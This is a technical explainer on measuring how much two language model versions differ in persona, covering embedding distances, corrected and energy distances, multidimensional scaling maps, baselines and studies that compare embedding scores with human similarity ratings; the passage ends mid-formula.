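# Measuring persona distance between language model versions with embeddings, stylometry and model judges

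## What is being measured when two versions are said to differ in persona?

Companies that build language models often replace them with new versions. A new version usually does better on tests of coding or mathematics. It may also be chattier or blunter, or use more bullet points, while giving the same advice. A model's persona is its usual manner of responding (its tone, habits and stance towards the user), as distinct from what it can do. A persona distance is a number meant to measure how much two versions of a model differ in persona over a given set of prompts.

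Users often notice a change in persona before anyone measures it. In February 2025 OpenAI began running ChatGPT on a new version of GPT-4o. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Character training*, called it the biggest subjective change he had ever felt between intermediate versions from any provider. The model had become chipper, used more emojis and asked more follow-up questions. Lambert found the change almost entirely undocumented and thought users were very far from having clear ways to measure it. According to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), when GPT-5 came out in August 2025, many users quickly noted that it did not behave socially like GPT-4o.

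### Versions, prompts and sampling

A model version is one release or checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's trained parameters). The name a customer types does not always identify a single version, because a provider can use it as an alias and later point it at a different version. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, for example, gpt-5.6 is an alias that routes requests to gpt-5.6-sol. Providers also retire old versions. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists two chat snapshots, gpt-5.2-chat-latest and gpt-5.3-chat-latest, in an entry from May 2026. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) describes a study in which providers withdrew two of the fifteen models before the researchers could run a follow-up check. Anyone who wants to compare a version with its successor should therefore collect the old version's answers while it is still available.

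The prompt is the text a user sends. The operator of a service often puts a system prompt before it, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) explain in *The Token Not Taken* that the model receives both as one sequence of tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks), along with any earlier conversation and retrieved documents. Lambert calls system prompts the easiest way to change a model's character quickly. So if a researcher queries the old version inside a chat product with a system prompt and the new one through a programming interface without one, the researcher is comparing two set-ups, and the model may account for only part of the difference.

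Even with all of this held fixed, one version can give different answers to the same prompt. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns these scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token, often by a weighted random draw. That token joins the sequence, and the process, called sampling, repeats. Each token affects the ones after it, so small chance differences can grow, and a reply that happens to open with "I'm" will continue differently from one that opens with "First".

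Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At zero the decoder takes the top token every time, but the output still sometimes varies between runs. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this variation to arithmetic. Computers round as they add, so the order of addition affects the last digits of a sum, and that order can depend on whether the provider's machines process a request alone or in a batch with others. If two tokens are nearly tied for the top score, those digits determine which one the decoder picks. For measurement, a version is therefore a distribution of possible answers to each prompt, and a single answer is one draw from it.

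### Persona as manner of response

Psychology has an older and more demanding concept of personality. In 1937 Gordon Allport, who helped establish the study of personality, defined it as "the dynamic organization within the individual" of the mental and bodily systems that determine a person's "unique adjustments to his environment". According to Bay Path University's *Allport*, he changed the last phrase to "characteristic behavior and thought" in 1961. Both versions place personality inside the person, as a cause of behaviour. In Allport and Murray's *Personality*, a pair of encyclopaedia articles, Allport also rejected any definition based only on a personality's effect on other people.

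A persona distance cannot meet that standard because it is measured only from the text that reaches the reader. The older word "persona" suits it better. The senses that Allport collected from Cicero include the way one appears to others, which may not be how one really is, and the part one plays in life.

Definitions written for language models leave out most of the internal processes. Lambert describes character training as crafting a model's traits in "the manner of its response, rather than the content". *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for finding differences between models, defines a "vibe" as "an axis along which a pair of texts can differ" in a way people can perceive, such as from formal to friendly. Under this definition, a reply is friendly relative to another reply.

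The two definitions also differ on whether content counts. Lambert's excludes it, while a vibe can include some. For example, Dunlap and colleagues report that Llama, a model family from Meta, gives controversial answers more willingly than GPT-4, which comments more on ethics and limitations. A warning about ethics is content because it adds a statement to the answer, but a user who sees one in every reply will take it for a trait of the model. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) offers a workable compromise. It counts any characteristic that distinguishes one model's responses from another's, unless people commonly regard that characteristic as a capability. The definition of persona used here likewise excludes capabilities but includes habits such as warning, refusing or asking questions.

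Another research tradition gives models personality tests written for people. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023), Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues define personality as "characteristic patterns of thought, feeling, and behavior", and they had 18 models rate statements such as "I am the life of the party" on a numbered scale. The ratings produce scores on traits like extraversion, but they do not measure how a model ordinarily writes to a user. Findeis and colleagues point out that such tests do not cover verbosity, formatting, follow-up questions or refusals, which are much of what people notice when a version changes.

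### One question, two answers

An invented example will serve from here on. A user writes: "I failed my driving test again. What should I do?" The older version of a model replies in a paragraph: "I'm sorry, that's a hard thing to hear twice. Have a look at the examiner's sheet and see which faults cost you the pass, book a couple of lessons on just those, and then get a new date while it's all still fresh. Did the same thing go wrong as last time?" The newer version replies with three bullet points:

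- Check the examiner's sheet for faults.
- Book two lessons on those faults.
- Rebook the test promptly.

The advice is the same, and a test that scored only the advice would give both replies the same mark.

### The common procedure

Most attempts to measure the difference follow the same steps, whatever kind of measure they use.

1. Put the same prompts to both versions, several times each, with the same system message and sampling settings.
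2. Represent each answer in a form that allows comparison, such as a list of numbers or a table of counts. A judge can work from the text itself.
3. Compare answers to the same prompt.
4. Average the comparisons over answers and prompts.
5. Read the average against a baseline, which is the score to expect when no difference of interest exists.

In *Mapping and Measuring the Behavioral Evolution of Large Language Models*, Qiao, Ding and Fan (2026) gave the same 10,000 prompts to 32 models from six families and represented each response as a list of numbers. For each pair of models, they measured the distance between the two responses to each prompt and averaged the results. By this measure, 21 of the 32 models were closest to another model in their own family. The distance between GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 was far larger than the distance between any later pair of consecutive releases. Among releases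 from 2024 to 2026, the distances between consecutive releases were broadly similar across families.

The meaning of such an average depends on the prompts. Qiao and colleagues drew theirs from 13 public benchmarks, including collections of school mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions. With prompts like these, getting a sum wrong can increase a model's measured distance from its predecessor, as can a change in tone. The average is a fair measure of how behaviour differs overall, but only partly a measure of persona distance. A researcher interested in persona would choose prompts to which both versions give answers with much the same substance, as in the driving-test example, or prompts like those users send.

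The wording of a prompt also affects the results, though perhaps not by much. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* compares two wordings of a request for a metaphor about time, with 50 answers from each of 13 models and the sampling settings stated. Most measures gave similar results for both wordings. The variety of answers pooled across all models was modestly higher with one wording, but variety within each model shifted less. Because the comparison covers only one topic, it is safest to use identical wording for both model versions.

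The baseline is the easiest step to leave out. Suppose the older version answers the driving-test question twice, recommending extra lessons once and a new instructor the other time. The two answers lie some distance apart even though they come from the same version. The within-version distance is the average distance between two answers by the same version to the same prompt, and the between-version distance is the same average for answers by two different versions. Only the amount by which the between-version distance exceeds the within-version distance can count as evidence of a change.

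Estimating the within-version distance requires several answers to each prompt. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) uses ten per prompt, and *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses 50. With only one answer per model and prompt, as in the average Qiao and colleagues compute, the measured distance between two models also includes each model's ordinary variation. They note that their average differs from the distance between the models' typical answers unless that variation is negligible.

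Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares the problem to checking that a laboratory scale gives the same reading for the same object twice before trusting it. His equivalent is a null test, which compares two independent samples from one unchanged model as if they came from different models. Kaplan measures rates of behaviour, so the difference between his two samples should be zero. An average distance between individual answers will be above zero in the same test, and that value is the baseline. As the closest published counterpart to his test, he cites Chen, Zaharia and Zou's comparison of the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, in which repeated answers from the same version differed at rates of 2.8% and 7.0%.

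### Embeddings, style counts and judges

An embedding is a list of numbers that an encoder model (a language model built for this purpose) assigns to a text, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. The list has 1,024 numbers in *Creativity Benchmark* and 4,096 in the work of Qiao and colleagues. The two driving-test replies would probably land near each other, since both are about a failed test, an examiner's sheet, lessons and a new date. The sympathy and the closing question would push them apart somewhat. But the comparison yields a single distance, which does not show whether the sympathy, the question or the layout was responsible.

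Stylometric features are countable properties of how a text is written. The older reply has 52 words, three contractions, one question and no bullets; the newer has 16 words, no contractions, no question and three bullets. Counts like these would readily distinguish the two replies and show exactly where they differ, but they leave out much of what the words mean. If the older version had opened with "I'm amazed, that's a hard thing to fail twice", most of the counts would barely change, but the character would seem very different to the user. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) uses 67 linguistic features to compute distances between models within one register, or kind of writing, and finds that models of the same family tend to cluster.

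A judge is a language model that a researcher asks to rate or compare other models' responses. A judge shown both replies would very likely pick the older version's as warmer and the newer version's as more concise. VibeCheck and Feedback Forensics both work from such choices. Unlike the other two measures, this one gives results in words that people use to describe character. However, it covers only the traits that a person or program selected for the judge to compare, and the results depend on the judge's own biases.

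The choice of representation can change the result even when the answers stay the same. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* ranks 38 models by how much their repeated answers vary, once using embeddings and once using a compression distance. The compression distance is based on how much better a file-compression program shrinks two texts together than separately. The two rankings put 115 of the 703 pairs of models in opposite order.

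### Three questions that one number can blur

People may use a reported distance of 0.2 between two versions to answer three different questions: whether the versions can be told apart, how large the difference is, and whether a person would call it a change of character.

One consistent difference is enough to tell two versions apart, even if it is trivial. If the newer version always wrote "re-book" where the older wrote "rebook", a simple program could sort replies containing the word without a mistake, but the difference would be too small to matter to a learner driver. Detection also depends on how much text one collects. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) treats detection and size separately. Its method samples several answers from each model to the same prompt, then reports a distance and a p-value (the probability of a difference at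 least that large if the two models answered alike). With GPT-4 as the reference, only SmolLM and Llama-3.1 differed significantly at the number of samples used. This doesn't mean that all the other models write just like GPT-4. More samples would probably have shown more differences, without making any of them larger.

The within-version distance is the natural unit for the size of a difference between versions. A between-version distance barely above it is small, even if the difference is certain. But an average can also be small because a change is rare. Suppose the newer version no longer sympathizes with upset users but is otherwise unchanged, and 10 of the 500 prompts in a test come from upset users. The other 490 comparisons show no change, so the average hardly moves, yet a user who turns to the model mainly on bad days would say it had become a different character.

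A distance between texts can't show whether people would see a change of character unless it is checked against their judgments. Dunlap and colleagues remark that frequent use of the letter "e" might distinguish two models but is unlikely to predict which one people like. In their comparison of Llama-3-70b with GPT-4, the traits that VibeCheck found were 80% accurate at identifying which model had written a response, but only 61% accurate at predicting which response people preferred. Guessing would be about 50% accurate for either. Even knowing which response people prefer doesn't show how they perceive the model's character. A learner driver could well prefer the bulleted plan because it is quicker to read, and still feel that the model had turned cold.

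## How is a distance computed from embeddings, and what counts as a large one?

Every embedding score depends on what the encoder learned in training. Developers usually train a sentence encoder by contrast. They collect pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer or a headline and its article, and process many pairs at once as a batch. The training program adjusts the encoder so that each text lands closer to its true partner than to the other texts in the batch. For a text x with partner y, a common loss (the number that training reduces) is

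loss = −log [ exp(cos(x, y) / τ) ÷ Σ exp(cos(x, y′) / τ) ]

Here cos is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. The sum runs over every candidate partner y′ in the batch, including the true one, and τ is a small constant that sets how heavily the loss weights wrong partners with high similarity. The loss falls when the true partner moves closer or the others move away.

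A model can usually solve this task by topic alone. If one pair in a batch is about a driving test and the rest are about soup and tax returns, the subject is enough to match it. Tone helps much less and can mislead, because an anxious question may have a calm answer and two cheerful texts may be about unrelated subjects. Developers often add harder wrong answers on the same subject, but these tend to differ from the right one in what they claim rather than how they sound.

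In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, topic affected cosine similarity far more than style did. When the prompts differed, the median similarity was 0.111 for two answers by the same model and 0.109 for answers by two different models, so a shared style added almost nothing. The study could not settle whether a shared style adds more when the topic is the same, but the possibility that it does is one reason to compare versions only on answers to the same prompt.

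### From two answers to two versions

For two embeddings a and b, the cosine similarity is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine distance between two embeddings a and b is 1 − (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖). The dot product a · b multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results, and ‖a‖ is the length of a as a vector. The distance is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, 0.5 for embeddings 60 degrees apart, 1 for embeddings at a right angle and 2 for embeddings that point in opposite directions. Many encoders return embeddings of length 1, and the cosine distance is then half the squared straight-line distance between them.

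Suppose a researcher has several answers from version A and several from version B, all to one prompt. Let D(A, B) be the between-version distance and W(A) and W(B) the within-version distances, each an average of cosine distances. Two further quantities are useful:

- The distance between mean embeddings starts by averaging A's embeddings, number by number, into one list μ(A), and B's into μ(B). The researcher then takes either the cosine distance between the two means or the straight-line distance ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖.
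- The corrected distance is 2 × D(A, B) − W(A) − W(B).

The last formula doubles the between-version distance because each pair of answers from different versions includes some of A's ordinary variation and some of B's. If the two versions answer alike, all three averages are equal and the corrected distance is zero. The researcher repeats the calculation for each prompt and averages the results.

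### A steady version and an unsteady one

If an embedding had only two numbers, each answer could be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper. In this example, version A's arrow always points at 0 degrees, while version B's points at +60 or −60 degrees with equal chance. On the driving-test question, B might gush half the time and be curt the other half, while A keeps an even tone.

Version A's mean embedding is (1, 0). Version B's two embeddings are (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), which average to (0.5, 0). Both means point in the same direction, so their cosine similarity is 1 and their cosine distance is 0, even though the two versions never give the same answer.

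The averages over pairs do show a change. Every answer by A is 60 degrees from every answer by B, so the between-version distance is 0.5. A's within-version distance is 0. Two answers by B agree half the time, at distance 0, and otherwise lie 120 degrees apart, at distance 1.5, so B's within-version distance is 0.75. The corrected distance is

2 × 0.5 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25

B's within-version distance (0.75) is larger than the distance between the versions (0.5), so a typical answer by B is closer to A's answer than to another answer by B. The right comparison for the 0.5 is the average of the two within-version distances, which is 0.375 because A's is 0. Comparing it with B's 0.75 alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that the change was smaller than the noise.

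The cosine between the means does not show the change because a cosine ignores length. A's mean has length 1, while B's has length 0.5 because B's embeddings partly cancel when averaged. For embeddings of length 1, the within-version distance equals 1 − ‖μ‖², where μ is the version's mean embedding. For B, this is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. Substituting this formula into the corrected distance gives ‖μ(A) − μ(B)‖², the squared straight-line distance between the two means. In the example, this is (1 − 0.5)², or 0.25 again. Researchers can therefore work from mean embeddings as long as they don't rescale the means to length 1 first.

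An appendix to *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* uses the same algebra to split the average distance in a pool of answers from several models into the average within-model distance and a part due to differences between the models' means. For 15 models writing metaphors on twelve topics, the pooled average was about 0.341 and the within-model average about 0.191. Differences between models accounted for the other 0.150, or 44% of the total. A share like this is easier to interpret than a raw distance. In the example of A and B, the between-model share is one seventh.

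These formulas assume that the researcher knows each version's full range of answers. With a sample, including each answer's distance to itself, which is always zero, makes the average within-version distance too small, by a fifth when there are five answers, and the corrected distance too large. Two batches from the same version would then score above zero on average. Leaving the zeros out removes the bias, although a single estimate can then be slightly negative.

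### Versions with the same average

The corrected cosine distance depends only on the two means, so it can still miss a change that leaves the mean the same. Suppose the embeddings have a third number, so that arrows can also point up and down. Version B still answers 60 degrees to the left or right, perhaps alternating between gushing and curt. A new version C answers 60 degrees up or down, perhaps alternating between joking and solemn. No answer by C matches one by B, but both versions have the mean (0.5, 0, 0). The between-version distance and both within-version distances are 0.75, so the corrected distance is zero.

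The energy distance avoids this failure by using the same formula with the straight-line distance ‖a − b‖ in place of the cosine distance. It equals zero only when two versions have the same distribution of embeddings. For B and C, the average distance is 1.22 between versions and 0.87 within each, so the energy distance is 2 × 1.22 − 2 × 0.87, or about 0.72. For A and B, the energy distance is 1.13 and the corrected cosine distance is 0.25, so values from the two measures aren't directly comparable.

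Maximum mean discrepancy starts from similarities instead. The researcher chooses a kernel, a function k(a, b) that is large when two embeddings are close, and computes

MMD² = average k within A + average k within B − 2 × average k between A and B

With cosine similarity as the kernel, versions A and B give 1 + 0.25 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is again the corrected cosine distance. A more common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²). With this kernel, as with the energy distance, the result is zero only for identical distributions. σ sets how far apart two answers must be before they stop counting as similar. At σ = 1, versions B and C score about 0.28. If σ is far too large, almost all answers count as similar, and if it is far too small, almost none do.

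This kind of sensitivity requires more data. Four or five answers per prompt may give a usable estimate of a mean when averaged over many prompts, but they give little evidence of whether a version's answers fall into one group or two. Comparing means is therefore a reasonable first step, and researchers can collect more answers on the prompts where a change in consistency would matter.

### The data kernel perspective space

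Model versions come in series, and a researcher may want to place a new release among all its predecessors and rivals. Helm, Acharyya and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space*, describe a method that needs only the models' answers. It turns each model into a point on a map:

1. Put the same m prompts to every model, r times each, and embed the answers.
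2. For each model and prompt, average the r embeddings.
3. Stack a model's averages in a matrix with one row per prompt. This matrix stands for the model.
4. For each pair of models, subtract one matrix from the other, square every entry, add the squares and take the square root. Divide the result by m.
5. Put these distances in a table and apply multidimensional scaling, which finds a point for each model such that the distances between points match the table as closely as possible.

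Classical multidimensional scaling computes the points' coordinates from a table of the distances between them. It squares the distances, then subtracts the row and column averages from each entry, adds back the overall average and multiplies by −½. This gives a table of dot products between the points, measured from their common centre. The leading eigenvectors of this new table, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, are the coordinates. Researchers usually keep only a few of these eigenvectors.

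A map of the versions starts to be useful with three, because it shows whether successive changes went in the same direction. The distances between consecutive releases don't show this. Suppose the second release is 0.3 from the first, and the third is 0.3 from the second. If the third is 0.6 from the first, the developer has moved the model twice in the same direction. If it is 0.1 from the first, the third release largely undid the second release's change, as might happen after users complained.

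Any published distance depends on the divisor in step 4. *Concentration bounds on response-based vector embeddings of black-box generative models* (2025) divides by the square root of m, not by m. If two models' average embeddings differ by 0.5 on every prompt, dividing by m gives a distance of 0.05 with 100 prompts and 0.025 with 400, while dividing by the square root of m gives 0.5 in both cases. Both divisors produce a map of the same shape, but only the square root gives a distance that doesn't shrink as the researcher adds prompts.

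Sampling has a larger effect when a study compares two particular versions. If each average comes from r answers, the squared distance at a prompt is too large by (W(A) + W(B)) / r on average. For the steady and unsteady versions above, the true squared distance is 0.25, but the expected estimate is 1 with one answer each and 0.325 with ten. *Consistent estimation of generative model representations in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) gives conditions under which the estimated map approaches the true one, but Helm and colleagues used a single answer per prompt in their experiments. A single answer is defensible when a study compares many models that vary about equally, since the extra distance is then similar for every pair, but it would be a poor choice for deciding whether one version differs from its successor.

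In one of their experiments, all 550 "models" were Meta's LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, each with a different sentence placed before every prompt. Half of the sentences described the achievements of the statistician Ronald Fisher, and half described his part in the eugenics movement. The researchers asked each model 100 questions about Fisher, and the first coordinate of the map clearly separated the two groups. A model's position also helped to predict how often it would answer yes to "Was RA Fisher great?", which was not one of the 100 questions. So a single sentence of context can move a model a visible distance. But these sentences changed what the answers were about, which is what an encoder registers best, so the experiment doesn't show that the map would separate a warm version from a cool one equally well.

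The distance also depends on the choice of prompts. Helm, Ohata and Priebe (2026), in *Black-box model classification under the discriminative factorization*, further trained 100 copies of one small model, 50 of them on data that included questions about politics. Five political prompts separated the two groups strongly, while five prompts on subjects absent from all the extra training separated them much more weakly, though still better than chance on average.

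They write the squared distance between two models at a prompt as a sum over the ways models can differ. Each term multiplies how strongly the prompt brings out a difference by how large that difference is. If a share ρ of all prompts doesn't bring out a given difference, then m random prompts all miss it with probability ρ to the power m. In the earlier example of a version that no longer sympathizes with upset users, 2% of the prompts came from such users. Fifty random prompts would include none of them 36% of the time, and 150 would include none about 5% of the time. Deliberately writing some prompts from upset users would require far fewer prompts.

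The 2026 method also replaces the comparison of means in step 4. For each prompt, Helm and colleagues compare the two models' whole distributions of answers, for instance by energy distance, and combine the results across prompts. This would separate B from C, which the 2024 method places at the same point on the map.

### Unrelated prompts as a baseline

None of these formulas determines what counts as a large distance. A dispute about whether language models all give the same answers shows how much the choice of baseline can affect the conclusion.

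*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 100 open-ended requests of the kind users make, such as a request for a metaphor about time. The researchers drew 50 answers to each request from every model and embedded them with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the average similarity among the 50 answers was above 0.8. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. By comparison, random pairs of answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The paper concludes that models repeat themselves and one another to a worrying degree.

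Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied with *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They repeated the random pairing, using answers to different prompts, and found a median similarity of about 0.11. A similarity of 0.8 is higher than 99.95% of such pairs. But a random pairing might pair a blurb for an invented religion with an answer about doubling the oxygen in the air. Any two sensible answers to the same question would be more similar than that, even if two different people wrote them. Jiang and colleagues do describe the random pairs as a reference for the scale and not a matched baseline, but they may have added that caveat later, since the reply quotes parts of their paper in a different wording.

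The reply's own baseline is stricter because it uses pairs of answers to the same prompt that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. To find these pairs, the researchers grouped the embeddings for 50 prompts into clusters and paired answers from different clusters, which gave a median similarity of 0.72. For 15 prompts, they had a language model label the main idea of each answer from its text alone, which gave 0.70. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed the 0.8 threshold. Much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured therefore comes from answering the same question in the same language and a similar format.

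The models seem to repeat ideas more than the prompt alone would explain, although by less than the comparison with random pairs implied. In the original study, 61% of same-prompt pairs had a similarity above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is 1.9 times the rate for different-idea pairs identified by clustering, and 3.1 times the rate for those identified by labels. How this compares with people is unknown. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot with paid human writers, but did not use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

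The baseline of unrelated prompts exaggerated the sameness that Jiang and colleagues were looking for, and it would hide a difference between two versions. Suppose the average similarity between two versions is 0.8. Compared with the unrelated-prompt baseline of 0.11, they look almost identical. If answers within each version average 0.805, as they did for the 15 models in the reply, the corrected distance is about 0.01 and the versions may not differ at all. If each version is very consistent, with an average similarity of 0.95 among its own answers, the corrected distance is 0.30.

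No single threshold works for all prompts either. Within-model similarity in the reply averaged 0.85 for metaphors about time and 0.74 for metaphors about food. The typical similarity between answers with different ideas ranged from 0.26 on one prompt to 0.90 on another. Even within one prompt, similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers share an idea. A pair that shared an idea had a higher cosine than a pair that didn't about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

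The dispute also shows that two-dimensional maps can mislead. Jiang and colleagues plotted the time metaphors from 25 models in two dimensions and saw two groups, one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues made such plots from newer models' answers, the two dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. According to labels assigned from the text, the river appeared in 81% of the new answers and the weaver in 14%, less often than the sculptor and the pickpocket. A two-dimensional perspective map can omit just as much variation, so it is safer to read distances from the full table.

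### The version as its own baseline

The first step is to compare outputs from the same version, because these can also differ widely. In *Are all LLMs the same?*, Kayser-Bril (2025) repeatedly asked models from three companies for a list of 200 dates in world history. On average, a list by ChatGPT and a list by Google's Gemini had 14 events in common out of 100, while two lists by ChatGPT had only 18. Most of the difference between the ChatGPT and Gemini lists was therefore also present between ChatGPT's own lists.

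To find how large a corrected distance can arise by chance, a researcher can shuffle the answers. For each prompt, the researcher pools both versions' answers, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and computes the corrected distance between the groups. The researcher then averages over the prompts and repeats the whole process a thousand times. If the real corrected distance is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones, the versions differ. Both versions' answers should go through the encoder in the same run, because when Schaeffer and colleagues recomputed embeddings with the same encoder, some cosines shifted by as much as 0.016, enough to matter for a small change.

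Shuffling shows whether a difference is real, but not whether it is large. To judge its size, a researcher needs to compare it with changes of known kinds. *SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026) reports distances between long conversations in which language models played characters, but these would probably be a misleading scale for a change of tone. When GPT-4o-mini played both sides, conversations by the same character were about 0.09 apart in cosine distance, and conversations by different characters were about 0.5 apart. Each character had its own occupation, city and problem to discuss, so the 0.5 probably reflects what the characters talked about more than how they talked. The same-character distance also varied with the model on the other side of the conversation, rising to 0.34 with DeepSeek-V3.2.

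Luo and Laban also track how far a character drifts during a conversation. They ask a probe question before the conversation starts, ask it again at a later turn, and take the cosine distance between the embeddings of the two answers. The same calculation would work for two versions of a model. With only one answer from each version, the distance would also include ordinary variation between answers, which Luo and Laban limited in their main comparison by setting the temperature to zero.

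An example from educational testing is closer to a change of version. In *Semantic Variability of LLM-Generated Replies Across LLMs*, Hao (2026) examined whether changing the language model that students chat with in a test changes the test itself. He took 61 messages from online conversations between people solving science problems together. GPT-4o mini and three models from the newer GPT-5.4 line (GPT-5.4, mini and nano) each wrote 100 replies to every message alone and another 100 with the whole preceding conversation included. Hao measured cosine similarity with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. The last column below applies the corrected-distance formula to his figures and gives the widest range they allow for any pair of models.

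| What the model received | Similarity, same model | Similarity, different models | Corrected distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 0.751 to 0.780 | 0.443 to 0.595 | 0.31 to 0.67 |
| Message and conversation | 0.715 to 0.795 | 0.475 to 0.604 | 0.22 to 0.64 |

The distance between every pair of models was large, even at the low end of the range. The three GPT-5.4 models were closer to one another than to GPT-4o mini. So replacing GPT-4o mini with one of the newer models would have changed the replies by far more than either model's own replies ordinarily vary.

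It is less clear how much of this is persona. A model replying to a message from late in a chat can still agree, ask a question or propose a next step, and those choices change the content of the reply as well as its manner. Differences in reply length may also have affected the embeddings. The settings differed slightly too, because Hao could set the temperature only for GPT-4o mini. These similarities come from a different encoder and much shorter texts than those in the Hivemind dispute, so his 0.6 can't be compared directly with the 0.7 reported there.

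Hao tested one known change by comparing each model's replies to the message alone with its replies when it also had the conversation. The median similarity was about 0.40 to 0.45 for all four models, at or below the bottom of the range for pairs of different models. Adding the conversation therefore changed the replies at least as much as replacing the model did. Different histories or system prompts alone could produce a distance between two versions as large as any between the models in his table.

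## How closely do embedding scores follow the similarity that people see?

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate how similar pairs of answers were. They compared the ratings with an embedding score and 24 other measures.

One of their examples is a pair of answers about linear graphs, diagrams whose points are joined in a single line. The first answer is long, with headings, formal notation and a list of applications. The second is short and has no headings. It also wrongly requires every point to have two neighbours, although the points at the ends of a line have only one. The answers' embeddings had a cosine similarity of 0.852. Three people rated the pair from 1 (as different as two answers to the question could be) to 5 (nearly identical). Their average ratings were 2 overall, 3 for meaning and 1 for form.

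### Twenty-five measures of similarity

Qiu and colleagues group their measures into five dimensions.

| Dimension | Measures |
|---|---|
| Semantic | Embedding similarity; sentence-level matching; two scores for shared wording (BLEU and ROUGE-L) |
| Lexical | Variety of vocabulary; how common the words are |
| Syntactic | Mix of parts of speech; mix of grammatical relations; mix and density of function words |
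| Structural | Length; paragraph density; use of headings; use and density of lists |
| Stylistic and presentational | Readability; concreteness; mix and strength of emotions; mix and density of punctuation; stock openings; stock closings; use and density of bold or italic type |

Each measure gives one similarity score for a pair of answers. For a quantity such as length, a smaller difference gives a higher score. For a yes-or-no feature such as headings, the score shows whether the two answers match. For a mix, such as the shares of commas and full stops, the score depends on how much the proportions differ.

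Sentence-level matching uses the same encoder as the embedding similarity but applies it to one sentence at a time. For each sentence in answer A, a program finds the most similar sentence in answer B and records the cosine. The average of these cosines is P. The same search from B to A gives R, and the score is

2PR ÷ (P + R)

In the driving-test example, the older version's reply has three sentences: the sympathy, the advice and the closing question. Suppose their best matches among the newer version's three bullets have cosines of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.4, so P is 0.5. The bullets all match the advice sentence well, with an average cosine of 0.7, so R is 0.7. The score is then about 0.58. The sympathy and the closing question lower it because neither has a close match in the newer reply. The embeddings of the two whole replies could still be close.

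### Ninety pairs and eight raters

Qiu and colleagues started with 500 pairs of answers from Infinity-Chat, the collection of user requests behind *Artificial Hivemind*. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. They dropped the most and least similar 5% by embedding and sampled 90 pairs from across the remaining range. Few of these pairs differed in headings, bullet points or stock opening and closing phrases, so they edited some answers to add such differences while trying to keep the content the same.

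Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the pairs, with three people per pair. In the first round they gave only an overall impression of similarity. A day later they rated the same pairs again, scoring meaning (what the answers say) and form (how they are written and laid out) separately. They received the instructions for the second round only after finishing the first, so the distinction between meaning and form could not influence their overall ratings. They were asked to judge how alike the answers were, not which was better.

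The raters were attentive and fairly consistent. Without telling them, the study included some pairs that contained the same answer twice, and 46 of the 48 ratings of these pairs were a 5. When a pair was shown again with its answers swapped, no rating changed by more than one point.

### Meaning, form and the embedding

The table gives Spearman correlations between selected measures and the average ratings. A Spearman correlation compares two rankings of the same pairs. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

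| Measure | Overall | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.400 | 0.417 | 0.140 |
| Sentence-level matching | 0.593 | 0.606 | 0.263 |
| Shared wording (BLEU) | 0.608 | 0.538 | 0.325 |
| List use | 0.205 | 0.161 | 0.590 |
| Length | 0.196 | 0.217 | 0.412 |
| Heading use | 0.085 | 0.108 | 0.389 |

Embedding scores follow perceived similarity in meaning moderately well. Their correlation with similarity in form is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.073 to 0.340). Checking whether both answers use a list, or neither does, predicts the form ratings far better. Sentence-level matching did better than the embedding on meaning, but with only 90 pairs the intervals overlap (0.462 to 0.722 for sentence-level matching and 0.220 to 0.586 for the embedding), so its advantage is plausible but not firmly established.

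Disagreement among the raters limits how high these correlations can go. Two raters' scores correlated at 0.445 on average for meaning and 0.688 for form. If r is the correlation between two raters, a perfect measure would correlate with the average of three raters at roughly √(3r ÷ (1 + 2r)), which is about 0.84 for meaning and 0.93 for form. Noisy ratings therefore explain some of the embedding's modest result on meaning, but not its low correlation with form, on which the raters agreed most.

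Form would matter less for persona distance if people ignored it when judging overall similarity. A plain correlation can't settle this, because answers with similar content often look similar too. Qiu and colleagues used partial correlations, which remove the part that a third variable explains. Writing O, M and F for the overall, meaning and form ratings, the partial correlation between O and F with M held fixed is

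(r(O,F) − r(O,M) × r(F,M)) ÷ √((1 − r(O,M)²) × (1 − r(F,M)²))

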